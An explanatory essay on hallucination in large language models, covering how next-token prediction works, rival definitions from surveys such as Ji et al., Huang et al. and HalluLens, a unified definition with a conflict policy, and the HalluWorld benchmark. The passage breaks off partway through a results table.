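# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, causes, and the division of remedies into external augmentation and internal intervention

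## What is a language model doing when it states a falsehood?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and their output is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Fluent output that contains a false or unsupported claim is commonly called a "hallucination", though researchers disagree about what the claim should be checked against.

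Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database that listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. In most of them, a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically citations of decisions that do not exist. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, although new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models for the decline.

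To reduce such errors, we need to define hallucination, explain why models produce it, and classify the remedies, some of which supply a model with outside information while others change its internal processing. All three tasks depend on a few facts about how the models work.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

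To produce a sentence from a list of probabilities, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can produce an essay by repeating this step. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44, and if the program picks it, the next token is "the" with probability 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" as the continuation is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

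Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so with the figures above "your" would come up about 15 times in a hundred. Chatbots generally sample, which is why the same question can get different answers when asked again.

A language model answers factual questions with the same loop. Given the text "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer should follow, we would expect a good model to make "Charles" very probable and, once that is added to the text, to make "Darwin" very probable. No step looks the book up in a catalogue or checks the answer against one. At this level of description, then, the model does the same thing when it states a falsehood as when it states a truth. The difference lies in the probabilities it assigns and, sometimes, in which token happens to be drawn.

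A token chosen early can strongly affect the rest of an answer, because each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) points out that once an answer has named the wrong person, adjusting the probabilities of later tokens may still produce a fluent sentence about that person. Correcting the error can require going back and removing the name.

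In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. The model apparently didn't know the date, but in three separate attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

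The model evidently spread its probability over different dates, since its three answers differ. If it had placed nearly all its probability on one date, sampling would almost certainly have returned that date each time. If it had spread its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, three draws would all differ more than 99 times in 100, and each would be right about once in 365. The real distribution was surely less even than that. Greedy decoding would have concealed the spread by returning the same date three times, and the repetition would not have been evidence that the date was correct.

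The instruction to answer only if it knew did not help here, and such instructions are probably unreliable in general because the model processes them as more input text. The instruction can raise the probability of "I don't know", but it does not by itself add a check on the answer, and in this case it did not raise that probability enough. Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical theory of why a well-trained model would put so much probability on dates it has no grounds for.

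In a second example from the same paper, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama (a model from Meta) were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, and so were the dates, since the dissertation is from 2001. But each title sounded like a dissertation in Kalai's field, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to doubt the wording.

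### Inside the network

A language model uses a neural network to turn incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities. The network amounts to a very long calculation on lists of numbers, and in most current models it follows a design called the transformer. The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, and much of the research on hallucination depends on distinguishing them.

Weights are the numbers learned during training. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. They stay the same while the model answers questions, and they are the same for every user of that version of the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes to make a particular prediction, and they change with every input. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of activations for each token in the text and passes them to the layer above. At the top, the model converts the last token's activations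 into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two main kinds of component. Feedforward components process each token separately, while attention heads connect tokens with each other. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, explain that a head can move information from one token's running list of numbers into another's. Attention is how a name on page three of a document can reach an answer the model is producing at the end. A layer contains many heads, which can pick up different kinds of information.

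Because the activations exist only during a prediction, researchers can intervene on them without retraining the model. They can record the activations to see whether they differ between true and false answers, or change them partway through the model's layers and observe what the model then writes.

### Pretraining and post-training

The weights start out useless, and training proceeds in stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The task is simple, but doing it well requires learning a lot besides grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". A network that learns to predict the last two words has learned a fact about literature, whatever form that fact takes in the weights.

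The task has no separate signal for truth. A false sentence in the training text pulls on the weights in the same way as a true one, and as Kalai and colleagues note, any large body of text contains errors and half-truths. (They also argue that a model would still produce errors if the text contained none.)

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that responds to requests. One part of post-training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable responses. In another part, people or automated graders score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable.

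Post-training often aims, among other things, to reduce hallucination. During post-training, developers can make "I don't know" a likely reply to a question the model cannot answer, or can fail to do so. Researchers call such a reply abstention. The model generates "I don't know" as a sequence of tokens, like any other reply, when it gives those tokens enough probability relative to the competing dates or names. Post-training changes the model's weights, and therefore these probabilities, but not the procedure that turns them into text.

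### Two sources for an answer

A trained model can draw on two sources of information when it answers. Parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, also called parameters, without being given a document. The context is the text it receives as input: the user's question, any documents added by the user or a search tool, the operator's standing instructions, and the part of the answer already written.

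Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. A document pasted into a conversation can therefore shape the answers in that conversation, but not in the next one unless somebody supplies it again. Parametric knowledge, which is stored in the weights, persists between conversations, but it cannot include anything more recent than the training text, such as an appointment announced last week. It is also hard to inspect, because nobody can read off from the weights what the model has stored about a given institute. Anyone can read the context, but the documents in it can be out of date or mistaken, or can contradict each other.

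No fixed rule determines whether a model follows its memory or the supplied text when the two conflict. Some researchers have tested this by replacing a name in a passage so that the passage points to one answer and the model's memory to another. Huang reports that the outcome of such tests could depend on which person or thing the question concerned as well as on the text supplied. Other researchers wrote a whole coherent account that contradicted the model's memory, and found that models readily followed it when it was the only outside account supplied. Huang infers that a reported preference for memory or context depends partly on how the experimenters wrote the conflict. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about general claims that models rely on their documents or ignore them.

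### Who is the director?

In this invented case, adapted from one at the start of Huang, the two stores conflict. An institute's old annual report names Ms A as director, but Ms B has since replaced her. A user gives the report to a language model and asks who the director is. Here are four answers the model might give.

| Answer | Where it could come from | Does the report support it? | Is it true today? |
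|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms A" | The context: the model copies the name from the report | Yes | No |
| "Ms B" | Parametric knowledge: some of the training text was newer than the report | No | Yes |
| "Ms C" | Neither: the name is invented | No | No |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | It names nobody | It names nobody |

The model can recall "Ms B" only if its training text covered her appointment and it retained that information. Otherwise, it can still produce her name by luck, just as a guessed birthday is occasionally right. Like the three birthdays, "Ms C" is a plausible answer of the right type that is not based on any evidence. "I don't know" avoids a false statement but leaves out a name that was in the report, and perhaps a second one in the weights.

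The user cannot tell from the answer whether the model copied the name, recalled it or made it up, because any of the three names could appear in the same short, confident sentence. To find out, the user would have to check the report and then a more recent source.

The correct answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the user had asked whom the report names as director, "Ms A" would be correct, even though Ms B now holds the post. If the user had asked who runs the institute today, "Ms B" would be correct, and the report would be out of date. The actual question, "who is the director?" with an old document attached, could mean either. People disagree about which of the four answers are hallucinations.

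## How has hallucination been defined?

The word "hallucination" came into computing through research on images, where it first described a useful technique. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to Baker and Kanade's work on computer vision, in which software adds plausible detail when it enlarges a blurry picture. Researchers on image captioning later used the word for an error, when a caption mentions an object that isn't in the picture. Language researchers also use it for errors, but they have checked text against different standards: the document a system received, the facts of the world, or the data a model learned from. "Ms A", the director named in the outdated annual report, is a hallucination by only some of these standards.

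### Translations that lost their source

Lee and colleagues applied the word "hallucination" to machine translation in 2018. They had found that translation systems sometimes produced output with no connection to the input sentence, and they used the word for this failure rather than for ordinary mistranslations, which get a word or a tense wrong. Ji and colleagues report that most later work on translation kept this meaning.

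Researchers often provoked these failures by making a small change to the source sentence, such as adding a stray word. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied failures that occur without such changes. They separated "detached" translations, which are unrelated to the source, from "oscillatory" ones, which repeat the same phrase, and showed that specific kinds of noise in the training text could produce both. According to *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), translation researchers were by then using so many overlapping definitions that it was hard to connect observations across papers.

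Because the definition concerns the link between source and output, it also suggested looking there for a cause. Lee and colleagues proposed that a hallucinating system relies too heavily on a few source tokens. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) discusses this alongside a rival hypothesis from 2021, that the system relies too heavily on the translation it has generated so far.

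A translation should contain what its source contains and nothing else, so someone who reads both languages can judge it almost entirely by comparing the two, without knowing whether the source is true.

### Summaries that add to their source

A summary is harder to judge, because a good one leaves things out, rephrases, and sometimes supplies background. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) therefore called a summary hallucinated if it contained any stretch of words that the document did not support, even if the rest was supported. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document.

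They then divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material the document doesn't contain. One article they used reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it combines terms from the article into a claim the article doesn't make. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", where the first name is extrinsic because it doesn't appear in the article.

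To find out how common such errors were, the team drew 500 BBC news articles at random from a test set. Each article came with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it, and four systems of the time also summarised each article, giving 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators checked every pair and marked any unsupported words in the summary. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

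Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles, and often included facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The rates of intrinsic errors differed much more, with these errors appearing in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 16.9% to 19.9% of the machines'.

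In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated machine summaries were true. They did not check the journalists' summaries, which were presumed factual. Across the four systems, only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic additions were judged true by all three annotators. For the best system, which started from the pretrained model BERT, the share was about 10%. The paper's main text gives that system's share as 6.6%, but the full results show that 6.6% is a share of all 500 of its summaries, 64.1% of which had an extrinsic addition.

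These figures probably understate how many individual additions were true, since the annotators judged each summary as a whole. A summary that added the correct election year but got the candidate's name wrong would count as false. Even so, most of what these systems added was unreliable.

By this definition, three quarters of the sentences the journalists wrote are hallucinated, so lack of support in the source can't be all that worries people. Maynez and colleagues accepted this and argued that a summariser may add background knowledge as long as it is true, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on the point.

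### From the source to the world

Ji and colleagues reviewed this work across summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation and other tasks. They described the standard definition of hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but used them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the hallucination is extrinsic, because the article does not mention such trials.

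The change moves some errors from the intrinsic class to the extrinsic one. Maynez and colleagues classed "former London mayor" as intrinsic, but it would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition because the article about Goldsmith neither confirms nor denies that Khan was a former mayor.

The survey also defined two related terms. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, which makes it the opposite of hallucination, and factuality is agreement with the world. Some earlier researchers had treated the source as the fact to check against, which made the two terms mean the same thing. Under the survey's definitions, a true statement can be a hallucination. Ji and colleagues say a model hallucinates even when it reproduces a real person's email address from its training text, because the address is not in the source it was working from.

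Defining hallucination as text that is unfaithful to its source requires a source, and a chatbot that answers a question from memory doesn't have one. Research on question answering had already met this problem. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination there, and noted that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. On that reading, "unfaithful to the source" means "false". Within about a year, surveys of large language models had explicitly adopted this wider meaning.

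### Factuality and faithfulness hallucinations

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (separate from Huang's 2026 review), argued that categories built for single tasks no longer fitted general-purpose assistants, whose errors are mostly factual. They proposed two main types. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the answer. The examples below are theirs.

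| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers the question |
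| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | Given a text that places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region, the model writes "mountain ranges" |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3 |

They split each factual subtype in two. A contradiction can name the wrong thing, such as Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell, or state the wrong relation, such as saying that Edison invented the light bulb when he improved it. A fabrication can be unverifiable, like the claim about the tiger, or an overclaim, such as the statement that the Eiffel Tower set off the global green architecture movement.

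Unlike the older definition, the scheme covers a chatbot that has been given no document, but it is very broad. "The capital of France is Paris" is true and no supplied text contradicts it, but the model has done the wrong task. The error in the equation is a mistake in division. If both count as hallucinations, so does nearly every mistake a language model could make, and a single hallucination rate would combine failures that have little in common.

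In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into three types. Input-conflicting hallucinations deviate from what the user provided, as when a model asked to summarise a passage about a friend named Hill writes about Lucas instead. Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict something the model wrote earlier. For example, an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, first names Adam Silver and later names his predecessor, Stern. Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict established knowledge, for instance by giving the wrong mother for Afonso II of Portugal.

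The two surveys define "context" differently. Huang and colleagues use it to mean the text supplied to the model, so the mistake about the Nile is a context inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the model's own earlier output, so the same mistake would be input-conflicting. A reader who compares rates of "context" hallucination across papers could easily be comparing two different errors.

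The name "conflict" is also a little misleading, because Zhang and colleagues include claims that nothing contradicts. They gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. It answered "Eihei-ji", a detail absent from the paragraphs, and they classed the answer as input-conflicting. They also treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting to keep the standard clear, though they concede that this includes harmless content such as an idea for a research paper. But they do specify what falls outside the concept, which is hard to tell from Huang and colleagues' examples. They treat ambiguous, incomplete and biased answers as separate problems, along with "Sorry, I don't know", which they class as "under-informativeness".

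### Training data as the reference

If any false statement counts as a hallucination, so does one that was true when the model learned it but is now false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected to this in *HalluLens*. Three of them had worked on the 2022 survey, and they wanted to return to its idea that hallucination is a failure to match a source. They argued that a language model's source is whatever it had access to, namely its training data and its input. They treated factuality separately, because judging it requires an authority outside the model.

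In one example from Bang and colleagues, a model with training data up to September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factuality error and not a hallucination. In a second example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the input, so they count it as an intrinsic hallucination. In a third, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. They call this an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the training data could support it.

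"Extrinsic" has therefore changed meaning again. For Ji and colleagues, an extrinsic claim goes beyond the document. In *HalluLens*, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. The 2022 survey counts the email address recited from the training text as a hallucination, but it cannot be extrinsic in the new sense because the training data contains it.

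Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality because the two problems respond to different remedies. A model will hallucinate less if it gives no answer when its confidence is low, but this adds nothing to its knowledge. Giving it current documents can improve its factuality.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so it is hard to check an answer against it. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by inventing names, like Storyhouse, that no training data should contain. In one of their tests, 13 models, most of them from 2024, answered 5,000 short Wikipedia questions. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the questions and got 27% of its attempted answers wrong. GPT-4o declined only 4% and got 45% of its attempts wrong, but it answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared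 with 32% for Llama. Because the answers were presumably in the training data, the benchmark counts each refusal as a separate fault, called a "false refusal".

The workaround does not extend easily to other tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which adopts the same distinction, notes that popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA fall between the two categories. Researchers could use them to test for extrinsic hallucination only if they showed that a model's training data could answer every question, and in general nobody has shown this. Bang and colleagues' definition also has the uncomfortable consequence that a model repeating a false rumour from the web is not hallucinating, because they don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it.

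The *HalluLens* vocabulary has not replaced the older ones. Four months after *HalluLens*, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality", which merges the two reference points that *HalluLens* had separated.

### The director again

The four answers to "who is the director?" show how far these schemes disagree. The old report names Ms A, Ms B now holds the post, and Ms C is invented. In the table, the report counts as a statement about who the director is.

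| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms A" | Not a hallucination | Factuality hallucination | Fact-conflicting hallucination | Not a hallucination, but a factuality error |
| "Ms B" | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Input-conflicting hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "Ms C" | Intrinsic hallucination | Both types | Both input- and fact-conflicting | Intrinsic hallucination, and a factuality error |
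| "I don't know" | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination, but under-informative | Not a hallucination, but a refusal |

Under all four schemes, the invented name counts as a hallucination and the abstention does not. The schemes differ on "Ms A", which the model copied accurately from the report but which is false. This answer is not a hallucination under the definitions of Ji and colleagues and of Bang and colleagues, because it matches the report. It is a hallucination under the other two surveys' definitions, which also require the answer to be true.

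"Ms B" is the only name that is correct today, but it is a hallucination under every scheme. This verdict depends on how one reads the report. If the report describes only the year it was published, "Ms B" does not contradict it, and Ji and colleagues would classify the answer as an extrinsic hallucination that happens to be true. Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic on either reading, because the name does not appear in the report.

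Under the schemes of Huang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, a model that answers with only a name counts as hallucinating no matter which name it gives. A slightly longer answer, such as "The report names Ms A", avoids this because it is both faithful to the document and true.

None of the four schemes grades errors by how much harm they do. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, makes the same criticism of research that labels statements only as hallucinated or not. If a system summarising a medical consultation wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient could receive the wrong care, whereas wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting is just as unfaithful but will probably do no harm.

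### How researchers use the word

Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners, and found no agreement on what hallucination means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the audit also found that the share of papers explicitly defining the term had fallen steadily since 2021.

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined hallucination as any factually incorrect output, and another 35% required the error to be confident or plausible. A further 21% defined it as output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. In this sample at least, three quarters of the papers define hallucination by factual error, and unfaithfulness to a supplied text, the meaning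 Maynez and colleagues used, has become a minority definition.

The requirement of confidence raises the question of how to classify hedged answers, which the four schemes in the table mostly leave aside. Suppose the model had answered "perhaps Ms C, but I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because the reader can see from the hedge that the answer needs checking. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

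### Is "hallucination" the right word?

Some researchers would rather not use the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% of those surveyed by Venkit and colleagues preferred "fabrication", though the base is unclear, since no whole number out of 171 respondents gives that percentage. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model that invents a court case hasn't misperceived anything. Ji and colleagues defend the term by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text likewise seems to rest on real evidence and is hard to spot at first glance. But this compares the person hallucinating with the reader of the text, not with the model. Huang and colleagues claim only a "loose resemblance" between hallucination in psychology and in language models.

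"Confabulation" arguably describes what the model does better than "hallucination". Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intent to deceive. The three wrong birthdays the model gave for Adam Kalai fit that description well. The term locates the fault in how the answer is produced rather than in perception, and unlike "fabrication", it doesn't imply deliberate invention.

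Kim and colleagues argue for keeping "hallucination" as the general term because confabulation covers only some of the errors. People who know that Noah built the ark will often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. The wording of the question misleads them, even though their memory has no gap. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues apply the term to a model's wrong answer when rephrasing the question, changing the instruction or changing the decoding settings produces the right one. They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist through all such changes.

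The number of errors that count as confabulations depends on which prompts the researchers test, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested two fairly small models with instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong responses were confabulations. When they added an instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty, the share fell to 4%, because most of those cases became expressions of uncertainty. This drop doesn't undermine their case against "confabulation" as the general term, since semantic illusions made up more than 60% of the wrong responses under either set of instructions.

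In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "bullshit" describes the false output of language models better than "hallucination" does. The term comes from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to whether a statement is true. They argue that a model built to produce plausible text is indifferent in this way. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the model is trying to report what it perceives and has misperceived it, which could mislead the public and policymakers about how to fix the problem. They reject "confabulation" for a similar reason, because it implies that something has gone wrong in a process that normally aims at truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike the "hard" kind, does not require an intention to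 mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

"Bullshit" is a poor replacement for "hallucination" because it does not distinguish false output from true output. Proponents of the term are right that the model generates both by the same procedure. But if the model is indifferent to truth, its correct answers are bullshit too, including "Charles Darwin" as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Researchers who want to count errors, or courts that want to name an invented citation, would still need a word for the output that is wrong. The term also implies that the errors occur because nothing in the model's processing tracks the truth. Experiments on activations can test that claim, so a name for the errors should not presuppose it.

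## Can one definition cover every case, and how does it change the measured rate?

Researchers disagree about whether "Ms A", the director named in an out-of-date report, counts as a hallucination, because they check the name against different things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose one definition for all tasks, which requires each researcher to choose and write down what to check the output against. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

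Even with a shared definition, researchers would have to decide how to count errors, and that decision can greatly change the measured rate. One leading model answers about 12% of the questions in a current test incorrectly, yet those same answers produce a "hallucination rate" of about 57%.

### A definition with settings

The definition has five parts:

- The reference world, W, is everything that counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, a web page or the state of a game.
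- The view, V, is the part of W that the model can see when it answers. A model summarising an article usually sees all of it, while a chatbot answering from memory sees none.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. For example, a retrieved document might override the model's memory.
- The claims, C(y), are the separate factual statements in the model's output, y.
- The truth function labels each claim true, false or unknown, given W, P and the user's input.

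An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. Here W is the real world, including the prize records. The claim about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the whole answer is a hallucination.

Because one false claim is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination, long answers do worse than short ones. If each of a model's claims independently has a 98% chance of being true, about 2% of its claims will be false, but an answer containing 50 claims will include at least one false claim about 64% of the time. A test that counts answers should therefore give a very different rate from a test that counts claims, even if both use this definition.

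V affects the verdict less than the other parts do. The truth function doesn't take it as an input, and in the Nobel example V is empty but the answer still counts as a hallucination. V is mainly useful for explaining why a model went wrong and what might have helped.

### The director under two policies

In the director example, suppose W contains both the old report, which names Ms A, and the institute's current staff list, which names Ms B. Ms C is in neither. A policy that the report overrides the staff list suits a user who wants to know what the report contains, while the opposite policy suits a user who wants to write to the director.

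| Answer to "who is the director?" | If the report overrides the staff list | If the staff list overrides the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Ms A" | True | False, so a hallucination |
| "Ms B" | False, so a hallucination | True |
| "Ms C" | False, so a hallucination | False, so a hallucination |
| "I don't know" | No claim about the director | No claim about the director |

The verdicts on Ms A and Ms B swap when the policy changes, although the model, the question and the facts stay the same. This improves on the two surveys' definitions, which counted any one-name answer as a hallucination, because one of the names is right once the policy is set.

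The definition doesn't specify which policy to use when sources disagree. Liu and colleagues accept that this choice can be subjective and don't claim that every task has a single correct order of precedence. They require researchers to state the policy and recommend stating it to the model as well. That seems fair to the model's developers, since a prompt containing an old report and the question "Who is the director?" includes no rule for choosing between the report and other sources.

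The definition is closer to a template that researchers fill in than to a common standard. Two teams can fill it in differently and report rates that can't be compared, but a reader could at least see why.

### Inventions that no source addresses

The label "unknown" causes a problem in another of the paper's examples. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which a retrieved document describes as a fictional country, with no real capital, from a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the claims about Freedstadt false and the population claim unknown, because no source gives a population.

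The answer still counts as a hallucination because of Freedstadt. But if the model had supplied only the population, the output would have contained no false claim and would have passed, even though the model would still have made the number up.

The paper presents earlier definitions as special cases of its own, but this gap makes that claim hard to accept in full. An extrinsic hallucination, in Ji and colleagues' sense, is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If W is the source, every such hallucination is "unknown", so none of them counts as a hallucination under the paper's definition.

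One fix is to add a rule to W that the source is complete, so anything missing from it is false. The paper's summarisation example includes such a rule, but only to catch contradictions. Applied strictly, the rule would make true background facts in journalists' summaries count as hallucinations, which is the problem Maynez and colleagues encountered.

The other fix is to widen W, but this works only where good records exist. If W includes a full register of court decisions, a decision that a model invents counts as false. An invented detail about a private person's childhood would probably stay "unknown" however much we added to W. The benchmark HalluHard avoids this problem by defining hallucination as a lack of grounding in a source.

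Liu and colleagues' definition also excludes most hedged claims. They want researchers to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and they include the second only if the model gives something falsifiable, such as a 70% chance. Even that can't be falsified by a single case, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. To find out whether a model's 70% claims are right, researchers have to collect many of them and check how many come true.

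### Does a false guess count?

Liu and colleagues define hallucination as an error in a model's internal picture of the world that becomes visible in its output. They intend this definition to exclude planning errors, in which the picture is right but the action is poor. They also intend it to exclude incentive errors, in which the model may register its uncertainty but answers confidently anyway because of its training or prompt.

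As written, the definition covers incentive errors. It applies to the claims in the output, and a confident false guess contains a false claim whatever led the model to produce it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which suggests that it had hardly any picture of when he was born, rather than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of grading models reward such guesses. If they are right, the birthdays are incentive errors, and they count as hallucinations under the formal definition but not under the explanation that accompanies it.

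The paper takes both positions on this. It later allows that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements based on partial information.

The formal version seems better to keep because anyone who has W and the output can apply it. Applying the exclusion requires knowing the model's internal state, which is difficult to establish even for researchers who can record its activations. Under the formal version, however, calling an error a "hallucination" does not identify its cause, and "inaccurate world modelling" becomes a hypothesis about why the errors occur.

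### Is the problem really calibration, or retrieval?

Liu and colleagues reply to researchers who regard hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On that view, the trouble is that models answer when they should abstain. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps but argue that it doesn't correct a wrong picture of the world. In their hypothetical example, an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) has to submit a form on a web page, but its internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would avoid a false claim by reporting that it is unsure how to go on, but it still wouldn't have submitted the form.

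This is a good argument that calibration is not enough to make an agent useful, but a weaker one about hallucination, because the agent in the example does not hallucinate by Liu and colleagues' own definition. Someone who holds the calibration view could accept the example and say that calibration had worked as intended.

Liu and colleagues agree that retrieving relevant documents substantially reduces hallucination, and explain this as a change to V that gives the model access to more of W. Others think retrieval can solve hallucination because they regard it as a problem of access to facts, but a model can still misread the documents or fail to settle a conflict between them. It also has to infer some answers that no document contains, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

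The paper predicts from this that retrieval should help most where W consists of individual facts in documents, and much less where W is the state of a running program or a web page that changes as the agent acts. The prediction is plausible and is the kind a unified definition should produce, but the paper gives no measurements to support it.

### A benchmark where software knows the truth

In May 2026 the same group released a benchmark built on the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, ask models about three kinds of artificial world:

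- Grid: 839 questions about 33 levels of a simple computer game with rooms, doors, coloured objects, fires and floods.
- Chess: 350 questions about chess positions and sequences of moves, with answers computed by a chess program.
- Terminal: 529 questions about logs of an AI agent working on 110 software tasks at a Linux command line.

Depending on the question, the model must report something in view, recall an earlier observation, predict the effect of an action, or combine information from several places. In the grid and terminal worlds, "uncertainty" questions test whether the model recognises the limits of the evidence.

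The table gives the share of questions that six of the tested models each got wrong. "Thinking" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Developers have released stronger models since.

| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 (thinking) | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
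| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
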